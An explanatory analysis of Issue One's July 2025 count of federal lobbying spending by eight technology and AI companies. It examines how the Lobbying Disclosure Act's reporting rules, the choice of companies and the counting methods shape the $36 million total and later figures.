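# Issue One's analysis of technology companies' federal lobbying in the first half of 2025

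## Who is Issue One, and what do federal lobbying reports disclose?

In July 2025 Issue One, a political reform group in Washington, D.C., published *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis of what eight technology companies had spent on lobbying the US federal government since January. Amelia Minkin (2025) put the total at $36 million and discussed it alongside the industry's push for a ten-year ban on state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The analysis was most likely published on 22 July, because a Meta lobbyist signed the company's second-quarter report shortly after 5 p.m. on 21 July, and Minkin describes the executive orders on AI that President Trump signed on 23 July as still in preparation.

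The eight companies are Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. Minkin calculated the $36 million by adding up amounts that they and their hired lobbyists had reported under a disclosure law. The meaning of that total therefore depends mostly on the law and, to a lesser extent, on who calculated it.

### Issue One

Issue One has given three different years for its founding: 2012 on its *About Us* page in July 2025, and both 2013 and 2014 on the page that has since replaced it. Two older groups, Fund for the Republic and Americans for Campaign Reform, merged to create it in 2014. It first worked on money in politics and later took up elections and the workings of Congress. In 2022 it launched a Council for Responsible Social Media.

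Issue One bases its claim to be "crosspartisan" on its councils of well-known people. The largest, the ReFormers Caucus, had more than 200 former members of Congress according to the group's *Impact Report* (2024), including the Republicans Trent Lott and Olympia Snowe and the Democrats Tom Daschle and Leon Panetta. Dick Gephardt, a former Democratic House majority leader, and Kerry Healey, a former Republican lieutenant governor of Massachusetts, chair the social media council. InfluenceWatch's *Issue One*, a profile from the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the group as only purporting to be bipartisan because the Democracy Alliance, a network of liberal donors, recommends it to its members. Both descriptions can be true, since a group can have bipartisan councils without having bipartisan funding. But Issue One's funding is mixed too, with 2024 donors that include the Hewlett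 and Packard foundations and Stand Together, the network that Charles Koch founded.

Issue One's *Financial Statements* (2026) show revenue of $6.9 million in the year to June 2025, less than half the previous year's $14.8 million. Nearly all of it came from foundations and major donors, who earmarked $441,375 for "Tech Reform". Issue One's list of donors for 2024 names none of the eight companies, but it also includes fifteen anonymous donors.

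Issue One also lobbies for particular laws. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, records support for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require social media platforms to protect minors from online harms. It also records support for comprehensive data privacy legislation and a bill to end Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. LegiList, a site that compiles the filings, lists only $10,000 in lobbying spending for each quarter of 2025. The *Impact Report* gives a far larger figure for "lobbying", $961,651 in the year to June 2024, but Issue One probably swapped the labels for lobbying and fundraising. The audited accounts for the same year put fundraising at $961,240, while the *Impact Report* gives only $177,706 for "Advancement", the group's word for fundraising.

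In the spring of 2025, Issue One responded to a request for information from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's working group on data privacy. The working group had issued the request in February and invited any stakeholder to answer, according to IAPP (2025), the professional association for privacy specialists. Issue One (2025) argued for data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect no more personal data than they need. In a press release, Issue One presented such submissions as a chance for civil society groups "to counter the influence of Big Tech".

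Minkin's employer therefore takes a side in the debate that her figures inform. *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes* (2025), the press release that accompanied her analysis, quotes Issue One's vice president of advocacy, Alix Fraser, as saying that technology companies spend "vast sums to buy influence". Issue One's position matters more for the choice of companies and the account of what the money was meant to buy than for the dollar amounts, which anyone can check against public filings.

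### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

Congress first required lobbyists to register in 1946. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 repealed those provisions and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*, replaced them with a detailed system of reporting thresholds. Congress amended the Act in 2007. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the filings and explain the rules in joint guidance, but they cannot enforce the Act, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia.

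The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. The same person must meet all three conditions. In the guidance's example, one lawyer at a firm contacts officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying, while a colleague spends 25 percent but contacts no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client.

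Whether lobbyists have to register also depends on how much money is involved. From 1 January 2025, a lobbying firm was exempt for any client that paid it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists was exempt if its total lobbying expenses for the quarter were $16,000 or less. These thresholds are irrelevant to companies the size of Meta or Microsoft, but they matter for small hired firms, whose work for a client can fall below them. Anyone over the threshold must register within 45 days.

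A "lobbying contact" is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a covered official on a client's behalf about legislation, policy and similar matters. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, agency heads and other senior appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered. "Lobbying activities" include these contacts and the planning, research and background work intended to support them. A chief executive who flies to Washington for one meeting with a covered official is probably not a lobbyist. But if her employer is registered, it must include her plane ticket, a share of her salary and the time an assistant spent writing her talking points in its lobbying expenses.

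Registered organisations then report every quarter, within 20 days of the quarter's end, or on the next business day if the 20th day is not one. According to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*, the reports for the first half of 2025 were due on 21 April and 21 July. The officials cannot grant extensions, so Issue One can publish a count within a day or so of the deadline.

### Inside an LD-2

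The quarterly report is called an LD-2, after its form. Meta employs its own lobbyists, so its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June is an in-house filing. It opens with addresses, identification numbers, and boxes that mark the quarter and whether the report is an amendment or a final one.

The report also gives a dollar amount. A hired lobbying firm enters its income from one client on line 12, and a company with its own lobbyists enters its expenses on line 13. The amount is a good-faith estimate for the whole quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, with a separate box for sums under $5,000. Meta's was about $5.8 million, as Axios (2025) reported the next day. The law sets no special record-keeping rules for this estimate. A company may have its staff track the share of their time that goes to lobbying, or it may enter the full cost of its Washington office plus whatever it spent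 on lobbying elsewhere, so two careful companies with identical operations could report different amounts.

Federal lobbying reports have a set of five lines for each general issue area. In each set, the filer gives the area's three-letter code, the specific issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists active in that area, and any foreign entity's interest. Meta filled in ten of these sets.

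| Code | Area | Some of the specific issues | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | Computer industry | AI, children's online safety, H.R. 1 | 13 | 13 |
| TRD | Trade | Export controls, digital trade | 9 | 13 |
| MIA | Media | Federal privacy legislation, spectrum | 8 | 13 |
| LAW | Law enforcement | Encryption, data localisation | 7 | 13 |
| HOM | Homeland security | Cybersecurity, election integrity | 5 | 13 |
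| TEC | Telecommunications | Subsea cables | 5 | 4 |
| ENV | Environment | Renewable energy | 5 | 4 |
| CIV | Civil rights | Meta's Community Standards | 3 | 13 |
| TAX | Taxation | Digital services taxes | 3 | 2 |
| IMM | Immigration | Visas for high-tech workers | 2 | 13 |

The filing does not divide the $5.8 million among these areas, so a reader cannot tell how much went to AI, or whether Meta spent more on visas than on undersea cables. The number of entries does not show this either, because a single phone call and a three-month campaign look the same on the form. Attributing a company's whole quarterly amount to one bill goes beyond what the company disclosed.

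The other lines also give little detail. Under "bodies contacted", Meta lists "U.S. SENATE" without naming senators or giving dates. Filers don't have to state which side they took. Issue One wrote that it "supported" the Kids Online Safety Act, S. 1748, while Meta listed the bill without stating a position. The Clerk of the House tells filers that a bill number alone is inadequate, because many bills are long and a client may care about only one provision. But Meta's entry for H.R. 1, the 2025 budget bill that for a time contained the state AI moratorium, gives only the bill's number and title.

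The thirteen people on Meta's report are all its own employees. Outside lobbyists appear only on their firms' filings, which presumably explains most of the gap between these thirteen and the 86 lobbyists Minkin counts for Meta in the half-year.

### Methods A, B and C

The box ticked on line 14 shows which definition of lobbying an organisation used to calculate the amount it reported. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions and is open to every organisation that reports expenses. Methods B and C let an organisation reuse figures it already prepares for the tax authorities. Method B is for charities, which report their lobbying under section 6033(b)(8) of the Internal Revenue Code, and Issue One could choose it. Method C is for businesses and trade associations subject to section 162(e), which stops companies from deducting lobbying costs from their taxable income.

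The tax definitions include state lobbying and "grassroots" lobbying, meaning efforts to get the public to press lawmakers, which the Act leaves out. They also cover fewer executive branch officials. A company that chooses method C must use it for the whole calendar year and may not subtract its state and grassroots spending to report a purely federal figure. A method C amount can therefore include spending on a campaign in Sacramento that a method A amount would omit, so a total that adds the two combines spending measured under slightly different definitions.

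Under method A, a company's in-house amount should already include what it paid to outside firms. Under the guidance, an organisation reports all payments to retained lobbying firms, whether or not those firms file their own reports, and its figure "should be greater than the fees reported by the lobbying firm". In one of the guidance's examples, a trade association spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000, so its expenses are $17,000, enough to require registration. The outside firm reports the same $7,000 as income on its own LD-2, so adding the two filings would count that money twice. A company with no lobbyists on its payroll makes no in-house filing, so the outside firms' filings are the only record.

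A company also has to ask each trade association how much of the company's dues goes to lobbying, and include that amount in its own total.

### What the reports leave out

Advertising is the clearest omission. The guidance describes a corporation that wants a road bypass and hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. Under method A, the corporation reports the cost of the plan but not the media fees. Other spending on public campaigns is also mostly excluded, unless the work supports contacts with federal officials. Under method B or C, the reported amount should include grassroots spending.

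Grants to researchers and think tanks are harder to classify. Research counts as lobbying activity if it was prepared for use in lobbying contacts, and general support for an institute would not normally meet that test. Meta's published list of outside groups it worked with in 2025 includes the Brookings Institution, the Cato Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, but gives no amounts.

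Method A amounts exclude state lobbying, with a small exception for state-level staff who help prepare material for federal use. This is a large gap in a dispute over whether states may regulate AI, since the same companies also lobby in state capitals and disclose that work under each state's own rules, where disclosure is required.

Money for elections is disclosed separately from lobbying. Registered organisations and their lobbyists report twice a year on contributions to federal candidates, party committees and presidential inaugural committees, and political committees report to the Federal Election Commission. Meta has a political action committee that gives employees' money to federal candidates, and it has set up two other groups to support candidates for state office. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that major AI companies and investors were putting almost $200 million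 into super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections, for the 2026 midterms. That is more than five times Minkin's $36 million lobbying figure, though it covers a different period and different spenders.

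## What did the analysis find?

Five of the eight companies spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024, and three spent less. Minkin gives each company's spending and its percentage change. The last two columns of this table use those figures to calculate the 2024 amounts.

| Company | First half of 2025 | Change on first half of 2024 | Implied first half of 2024 | Implied change in dollars |
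|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.8 million | +1.5% | $13.6 million | +$0.2 million |
| Alphabet | $7.8 million | +7% | $7.3 million | +$0.5 million |
| ByteDance | $5.4 million | −11% | $6.1 million | −$0.7 million |
| Microsoft | $5.2 million | +2% | $5.1 million | +$0.1 million |
| Nvidia | $1.6 million | +388% | $330,000 | +$1.3 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | +44% | $830,000 | +$370,000 |
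| Snap | $580,000 | −9% | $640,000 | −$60,000 |
| X | $340,000 | −9% | $370,000 | −$30,000 |
| All eight | $35.9 million | +5% | $34.2 million | +$1.7 million |

Minkin dates X's $340,000 to the first half of 2024 and then compares it with "the same period in 2024". The first date is a mistake and should be the first half of 2025.

### Where the increase came from

The eight companies together spent about $1.7 million, or 5 percent, more than a year earlier. Nvidia added about $1.3 million and OpenAI almost $400,000, which accounts for nearly the whole increase. The other six companies' combined spending barely changed, because cuts at ByteDance, Snap and X offset increases at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

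Nvidia's 388 percent increase is striking mainly because the chipmaker had spent so little before. Even after the increase, it spent less than an eighth of what Meta did. Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance and Microsoft still accounted for 90 percent of the total. Lobbying spending by the large, established companies was roughly level, while spending by two companies at the centre of the AI boom grew fast from a low base.

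These sums use rounded figures, so the $1.7 million could be off, but by less than $200,000. Readers can also check the figures for several companies individually against other reports of the filings.

Axios (2025) reported two quarterly amounts for OpenAI that add up to $1.18 million, which matches Minkin's figure. Axios also found $150,000 of lobbying by OpenAI's nonprofit, which Minkin seems to have left out.

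Other sources also support Nvidia's figure. ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies to disclose their lobbying, reports that Nvidia spent $3.46 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) puts the third quarter at $1.9 million, which leaves $1.56 million for the first half. Companies round their reports to the nearest $10,000, and the only rounded amount for the first half of 2024 that gives a 388 percent rise is $320,000. Nvidia's increase was therefore closer to $1.2 million than to $1.3 million.

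The implied amount for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in the first half of 2024 also matches other reports. *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* (Minkin, 2025) put the company's spending for all of 2024 at $10.4 million, including $2.3 million in the fourth quarter, and Axios (2024) reported $2 million for the third. Subtracting those two quarters leaves $6.1 million for the first half, the same as in the table.

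Meta's total may be slightly too low. Quiver Quantitative (2025), a data service that posts automated notices of new filings, listed Meta's second-quarter spending as $5.77 million, but another of its notices listed $5.96 million. Meta may have amended its report. The higher amount fits better with the $26.29 million that Issue One later counted for the whole year. Axios reported about $8 million for the first quarter and $5.8 million for the third, and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported $6.5 million for the fourth, which leaves about $6 million for the second. If Meta did amend the report, it spent about $14 million in the half-year, and its increase was closer to 3 percent than 1.5 percent.

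### Were the sums "record-breaking"?

Minkin wrote that the industry's biggest players "poured record-breaking sums into lobbying" in the first half of 2025. The press release for Minkin's analysis repeats the phrase but omits the company figures needed to check the claim.

Minkin documents a record only for Meta, which spent $13.8 million, its highest total for the first half of any year since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009. That was only slightly more than in the first half of 2024. Meta's larger increase came in 2024, when its annual spending rose by 27 percent, according to Minkin.

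OpenAI must have set a record as well, but this means little because it hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023 and had only one earlier first half to beat. Nvidia's case is more substantial. According to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, a review of 2025, Nvidia returned to federal lobbying in December 2022 and spent $6.19 million from then until the end of 2025. It spent $4.95 million of that in 2025 and $640,000 in 2024, which leaves only about $600,000 for the period before 2024. Nvidia spent more in the first six months of 2025 than in the previous two years combined.

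ByteDance, Snap and X cannot have set half-year spending records, because each spent less than it had a year earlier. Microsoft probably didn't set one either. It spent $5.2 million in the first half of 2025, but averaged about $5.3 million per half in 2023, when it spent about $10.6 million in total. The evidence for Alphabet is inconclusive, because its spending was rising but its 2024 total was not a record.

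The eight companies' combined spending may still have been the highest for any first half, though Minkin did not claim this in July. *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025), published in October, did claim a combined record for the third quarter, but for a group that no longer included Nvidia. "Record-breaking" fairly describes Meta and the two fast-growing AI companies, but it is misleading when applied to each of the eight companies.

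### The lobbyist counts

Minkin also counted 86 lobbyists for Meta, or one for every six members of Congress, and 41 for ByteDance, or one for every 13. These ratios are correct for a Congress of 535 members. But she writes that the companies "hired" the lobbyists, which makes them sound like staff.

The counts cover everyone named on the lobbying reports, including people at outside firms, who could have had other clients. An outside lobbyist who spends a few hours a month on Meta's business can count the same as an employee who does nothing else. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists for six companies in the second quarter of 2026, including 31 at private firms that represented two or more of the six.

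The ratio of one Meta lobbyist to every six members of Congress has another weakness, because lobbyists aren't each assigned six members and many of them also lobby the White House and federal agencies.

Changes in these counts do not reliably indicate changes in spending. Issue One counted 65 Meta lobbyists in 2024, and OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, likewise reports that Meta added 21 in 2025, an increase of about a third, although its spending barely rose in the first half of the year. Meta may have hired more outside lobbyists for small amounts of work, but the counts alone cannot confirm this. ByteDance's count fell from 55 in 2024 to 41.

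The number of lobbyists also depends on the period covered. A year-to-date count includes everyone named in any report so far that year, so it can only grow. Meta's rose from 86 at mid-year to 87 after nine months and 89 by the end of 2025. In 2026 Issue One switched to counting single quarters. Its *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) lists 88 lobbyists for Alphabet from January to March, and the group counted 111 for the next quarter. Meta had 86 in both quarters.

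### What the companies spent afterwards

Issue One covered the same eight companies for all of 2025, and its review of the second quarter of 2026 gives figures for each of them.

| Company | All of 2025 | Change on 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | +8% | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $16.62 million | +12% | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | −2% | about $3 million |
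| ByteDance | $8.3 million | −20% | $1.88 million, with TikTok's US joint venture |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | +70% | $1.2 million |
| Snap | $1.02 million | +7% | $240,000 |
| X | $720,000 | no change | $190,000 |

Some of the mid-year changes did not last. Snap's lobbying spending was down 9 percent in July 2025 but finished the year up 7 percent, above its previous record of $950,000, set in 2024. X made up its shortfall, while Microsoft's small increase became a small decrease. For companies as small as Snap and X, a few tens of thousands of dollars is enough to change whether spending rises or falls.

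Meta remained the biggest spender. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg's figures, reports that no company in any industry spent more in 2025. Its growth did not continue into 2026. Meta spent $13.1 million in the first half of the year, about 5 percent less than in the first half of 2025. That total combines $7.1 million in the first quarter, from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $5.99 million in the second, from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the third quarter, Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), compared with $5.8 million a year earlier.

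ByteDance's lobbying spending kept falling, and at a faster rate. By 2026 its US business had moved to a joint venture that reports its lobbying separately. ByteDance itself spent $1.14 million in the second quarter (Issue One, 2026), and the joint venture spent $740,000. Their combined $1.88 million was well below the $2.7 million that ByteDance had averaged per quarter in early 2025. The most likely reason is that TikTok's sale to American and other investors, which President Trump brokered, removed the threat of a ban.

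Sources differ on Alphabet's lobbying spending. By Issue One's figures, it grew 7 percent in the first half of 2025 and 12 percent over the full year. Bloomberg's total for the year was $13.1 million, about $3.5 million lower than Issue One's. Fortune notes that Alphabet files some of its reports through subsidiaries, and not every count includes the same ones. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, puts Google's spending at about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026 and describes this as roughly level with previous years.

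The rise in AI companies' lobbying spending has lasted better than the other trends from mid-2025. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's spending rose less steadily. It tripled between the second and third quarters of 2025, to $1.9 million, then fell to about $1.5 million in the fourth. Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, puts Nvidia's spending at $1.29 million for the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia spent another $1.25 million in the second quarter, bringing its total for the half-year to about $2.5 million, about 60 percent more than in the first half of 2025.

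Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, was missing from Minkin's list, although it spent about as much on lobbying as OpenAI. The amounts Axios reported for Anthropic add up to $1.27 million for the first half of 2025, more than Snap and X spent together. Leaving it out made the AI companies' contribution to the growth look smaller than it was. Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025 and $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. Issue One has since added it to its reviews.

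Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly $6 million in all, according to *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts the total at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier.

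POGO's count is probably wider than Issue One's, since its percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's amounts for the three companies add up to $4.42 million. If the lower third-quarter total is comparable with Issue One's, spending rose by about a third in three months. The three companies do not all want the same thing from Washington, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight.

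## How much do the totals depend on the way of counting?

Minkin's list does not include Amazon, which would raise the combined total from $36 million to about $45 million. Axios reported that Amazon spent $4.3 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $4.5 million in the second. That $8.8 million would rank Amazon second, behind Meta and $1 million ahead of Alphabet.

### Which companies count

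The analysis also leaves out Apple, which spent $2.5 million in the first quarter, more than OpenAI, Snap and X together spent in six months. At that rate, including Apple would have brought the six-month total to nearly $50 million. Oracle also spent $2.5 million in the first quarter.

Minkin describes her eight companies as among the largest in technology, AI and social media, but doesn't say why she chose them. The list probably grew out of Issue One's earlier work on social media. All six companies in its April 2025 total own a social platform, if Microsoft's LinkedIn and Alphabet's YouTube count. Issue One added OpenAI and Nvidia in July, which made it a list of AI companies as well. Leaving out Amazon then became hard to justify, because Amazon's second-quarter lobbying covered both AI and Section 230, the liability shield on which Issue One also lobbies.

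The omission makes the industry's spending look smaller, and it means that $36 million is the total for eight selected companies, not for "Big Tech" as a whole. For all of 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives a total of more than $100 million for the top technology and AI companies, including $17.89 million for Amazon. Issue One's total for the same year was $71 million.

Issue One has also changed its list several times.

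| Period | Who is counted | Combined total |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Six companies: Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, X | $17.5 million |
| January–June 2025 | Eight: the six plus Nvidia and OpenAI | $36 million |
| January–September 2025 | Seven: the eight without Nvidia | $50 million |
| All of 2025 | The same eight as in January–June | $71 million |
| January–March 2026 | Eleven: the eight plus Anthropic and two trade associations | $20 million |
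| January–June 2026 | The same eleven | $41.8 million |

Subtracting one of these totals from another can give a false result because they cover different sets of companies. In *Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table*, Minkin reported OpenAI's first-quarter spending but left it out of her $17.5 million total for the original six companies. Those six spent $33.1 million in the half-year, so their spending fell to about $15.6 million in the second quarter. Most of the drop came from Meta, which cut its spending from $8 million to $5.8 million. Subtracting Minkin's total from the $36 million half-year total, which includes more companies, gives $18.5 million for the second quarter and wrongly suggests an increase.

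The October total leaves out Nvidia, which causes a similar problem. Subtracting the July total from the October one suggests that the companies spent $14 million in the third quarter, although Minkin correctly gives roughly $16 million for the seven she counted. Subtracting the October total from the full-year one suggests that spending jumped to $21 million in the fourth quarter, but without Nvidia the fourth-quarter figure is also about $16 million.

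The July and full-year totals for 2025 cover the same eight companies. Comparing them shows that the companies spent about $35 million in the second half of the year, slightly less than in the first. Each of Issue One's comparisons with the previous year also uses the same companies for both years.

Issue One's 2026 list of 11 companies seems to include trade associations, although Issue One describes it as 11 companies "along with their leading trade associations". The review names nine companies and two associations, TechNet and NetChoice, if ByteDance and TikTok's US joint venture count as one company. Their second-quarter amounts add up to $21.5 million. Adding the first quarter's $20.3 million gives the full $41.8 million, so the total does not include Amazon or Apple. The $41.8 million covers all six months, although the review's subheading dates it to April to June.

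Issue One restated the total for the first half of 2025 as $38 million for this wider list. Adding Anthropic's $1.27 million to the total for the original eight gives $37.2 million. That leaves a little under $1 million for the two associations, which is consistent with the $500,000 they spent in the second quarter of 2026. Spending by those on the wider list therefore rose by 10 percent in a year, to $41.8 million. Comparing $41.8 million with the original $36 million would give an increase of 16 percent, but part of that comes from adding names.

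Even the 10 percent growth figure depended on one late filing. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* first reported $41 million in spending and growth of 8 percent, because TikTok's joint venture had missed the filing deadline. Adding the venture's $740,000 raised the growth figure to 10 percent.

### Which filings count

Issue One's figure for Alphabet is $7.8 million, while Axios's two quarterly figures for Google add up to about $6.2 million. They can both be right, because Alphabet reports its lobbying through several subsidiaries and Axios's figures match the filings of one of them, Google Client Services LLC, which employs Google's lobbyists. Quiver Quantitative lists Google Client Services' second-quarter spending as $3.17 million.

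The largest of the others is probably Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. LegiList records $520,000 of lobbying by Waymo in each of the first two quarters of 2025, which accounts for almost two thirds of the gap. The same calculation works for other periods.

| Period | Issue One's figure for Alphabet | Google | Waymo | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.8 million | $3.0 million | $520,000 | about $300,000 |
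| Second quarter of 2025 | $4.0 million | $3.17 million | $520,000 | about $300,000 |
| All of 2025 | $16.62 million | $13.10 million | $2.22 million | $1.3 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.13 million | $2.86 million | $930,000 | $340,000 |

The Google figure for all of 2025 is Bloomberg's total for Alphabet, which seems to cover only Google Client Services. If so, the $3.5 million difference between Bloomberg and Issue One has the same cause as the smaller difference with Axios. The remainder is steady at around $300,000 a quarter, which suggests that Issue One adds the same few smaller filings each time.

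One of them may be for Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying data, lists filings for Wing only from an outside firm, Holland & Knight. If Wing has no in-house filing, adding the firm's income does not double-count any spending.

Issue One may have counted the fees of two other outside firms twice. According to congress.wiki, Off Hill Strategies has reported about $200,000 over four filings for Google Client Services, and McLarty Inbound has reported $230,000 over five for Waymo. Google's and Waymo's own amounts should already include those fees. If Issue One added them again, it double-counted roughly $190,000 in the half-year, or about 2 percent of Alphabet's total.

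Issue One probably did not add outside firms' fees to the companies' own totals, judging by its figures for Meta and Nvidia. Meta's in-house amounts of $8 million and $5.77 million add up to Issue One's $13.8 million, even though many of the 86 lobbyists Minkin counted for Meta work at outside firms. Nvidia's two quarterly amounts, $940,000 and $620,000, also match her figure. She appears to have counted lobbyists from every filing but money only from the companies' own, which is the right way to count both.

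The 2026 totals count some money twice because they include the trade associations TechNet and NetChoice. Member companies' own amounts should already include the part of their dues that pays for the associations' lobbying. The overlap is at most the associations' own $500,000 a quarter, just over 2 percent of the total.

Including subsidiaries is reasonable, but it changes which issues the total covers. All 30 of the filings that LegiList covers for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, concern transportation. According to Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, Alphabet's spending rose by about $400,000 between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Waymo's rose by $410,000 over the same period, while Google's fell slightly. The increase in Alphabet's total is therefore weak evidence of Google's interest in AI or social media bills.

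### Higher counts for OpenAI and other AI companies

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI spent $1.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to a summary in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. Issue One's figure was $1.2 million, which covered only OpenAI's for-profit company.

Adding the nonprofit's $150,000 still leaves more than $400,000 unexplained. The Financial Times may have added the income of outside firms to OpenAI's in-house amount. It quoted one of OpenAI's outside lobbyists, Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper. If so, it counted those fees twice, because the in-house amount already includes them. The newspaper's 2023 figure of $380,000 is also higher than the roughly $250,000 that Issue One's totals imply.

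OpenAI spent about $1.76 million in all of 2024, based on Issue One's figures for 2025, so a simpler possibility is that someone attached that total to the wrong period. The filings are consistent with both explanations, but neither is a reason to prefer $1.8 million to $1.2 million.

The Project On Government Oversight's figures for 2026 are higher in a similar way. POGO counts about $37 million of lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024. Roughly half of that, or about $18.5 million, was in the first nine months of 2026. The companies' own reports for the first half and 24 Orë's total for the third quarter add up to about $14 million.

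Spending by OpenAI's nonprofit could not account for a gap of more than $4 million unless it had grown enormously. The gap most likely comes from outside firms' fees, which should already be included in the companies' in-house amounts because all three employ their own lobbyists. POGO's growth rates are less affected than its totals, as long as it counted the same way each quarter. Its $7.5 million for the third quarter is not comparable with any of Issue One's amounts.

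### Google's executives

Alphabet's figure has a different problem, whichever subsidiaries are included. In August 2025, three weeks after Minkin's analysis, *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* described why Google had set up Google Client Services. The report came from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates technology companies, and relied partly on unnamed current and former employees.

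Google used to report the cost of its executives' lobbying, as most companies do. In early 2020 it moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary. Nobody left at the main company spent more than 20 percent of their time on lobbying, so Google concluded that it no longer had to register. The subsidiary does register, but the executives don't work for it, so when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, meets a senator, neither company reports a share of his salary.

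That share could be large. Pichai was paid nearly $226 million for 2022. Most of that would count towards the cost of his time, because lawyers told the project that stock awards are included. The project calculated that a week of his lobbying would have cost at least $4.3 million, more than Google Client Services reported for either of the first two quarters of 2025. This is an extreme example, and Google would not give the actual amount.

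The reorganisation explains less of the fall in Google's reported spending than the project suggests. Google reported $21.2 million in 2018, $11.8 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. More than two thirds of that decline came in 2019, before the subsidiary began to file. The best evidence that the reorganisation had an effect is the drop from $2.74 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020, but the pandemic began in that quarter and Google had also been restructuring its Washington office.

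Google told the project that the subsidiary was "a technical change" that "fully complies with disclosure laws". William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited the American Bar Association's manual on lobbying law, disagreed, arguing that the two companies should file a consolidated report because the subsidiary lobbies only for Google.

Whoever is right about the law, the arrangement makes it harder to compare companies. In Minkin's figures, Meta spent $6 million more than Alphabet, but some of that difference may come from executive time that Meta reports and Google does not. The figure for Alphabet's growth, 7 percent, is more reliable because Google used the same arrangement in both years.

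### The daily average

Minkin also expressed the $36 million as roughly $320,000 for every day that Congress was in session. That implies about 112 session days, more than either chamber held. The official count in the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2025) is 106 days for the Senate and 92 for the House up to 30 June.

She seems to have counted every day on which at least one chamber of Congress met. The Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings, comes out for each such day, with rare exceptions. The 26 June issue was number 110 for the year and the 3 July issue was number 115, so a count of 112 by the end of June is about right.

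Issue One did not keep to this method for the rest of 2025.

| Period | Published average per session day | Days implied | Days the Senate met | Days the House met | Average per calendar day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $320,000 | 112 | 106 | 92 | $199,000 |
| January–September 2025 | nearly $400,000 | 125 | 150 | 128 | $183,000 |
| All of 2025 | nearly $330,000 | 215 | 185 by 30 November | 172 | $195,000 |

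October's "nearly $400,000" is the exception. The Senate had met on 150 days by the end of September, according to the Congressional Record, so dividing by the days on which at least one chamber met gives at most $333,000. Minkin probably divided by the House's 128 days instead, which gives $391,000. The House's 92 days would have given the same $391,000 in July, so the apparent jump between the two editions came from the change of divisor, not from higher daily spending by the companies.

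For the full year, Issue One apparently went back to counting days when either chamber met. The Congressional Record for 2 January 2026, near the end of the 2025 session, was number 219, and dividing $71 million by 219 days gives an average of about $324,000 a day. Dividing it by the 172 days in the House of Representatives' *House Calendars* (2026) gives about $413,000.

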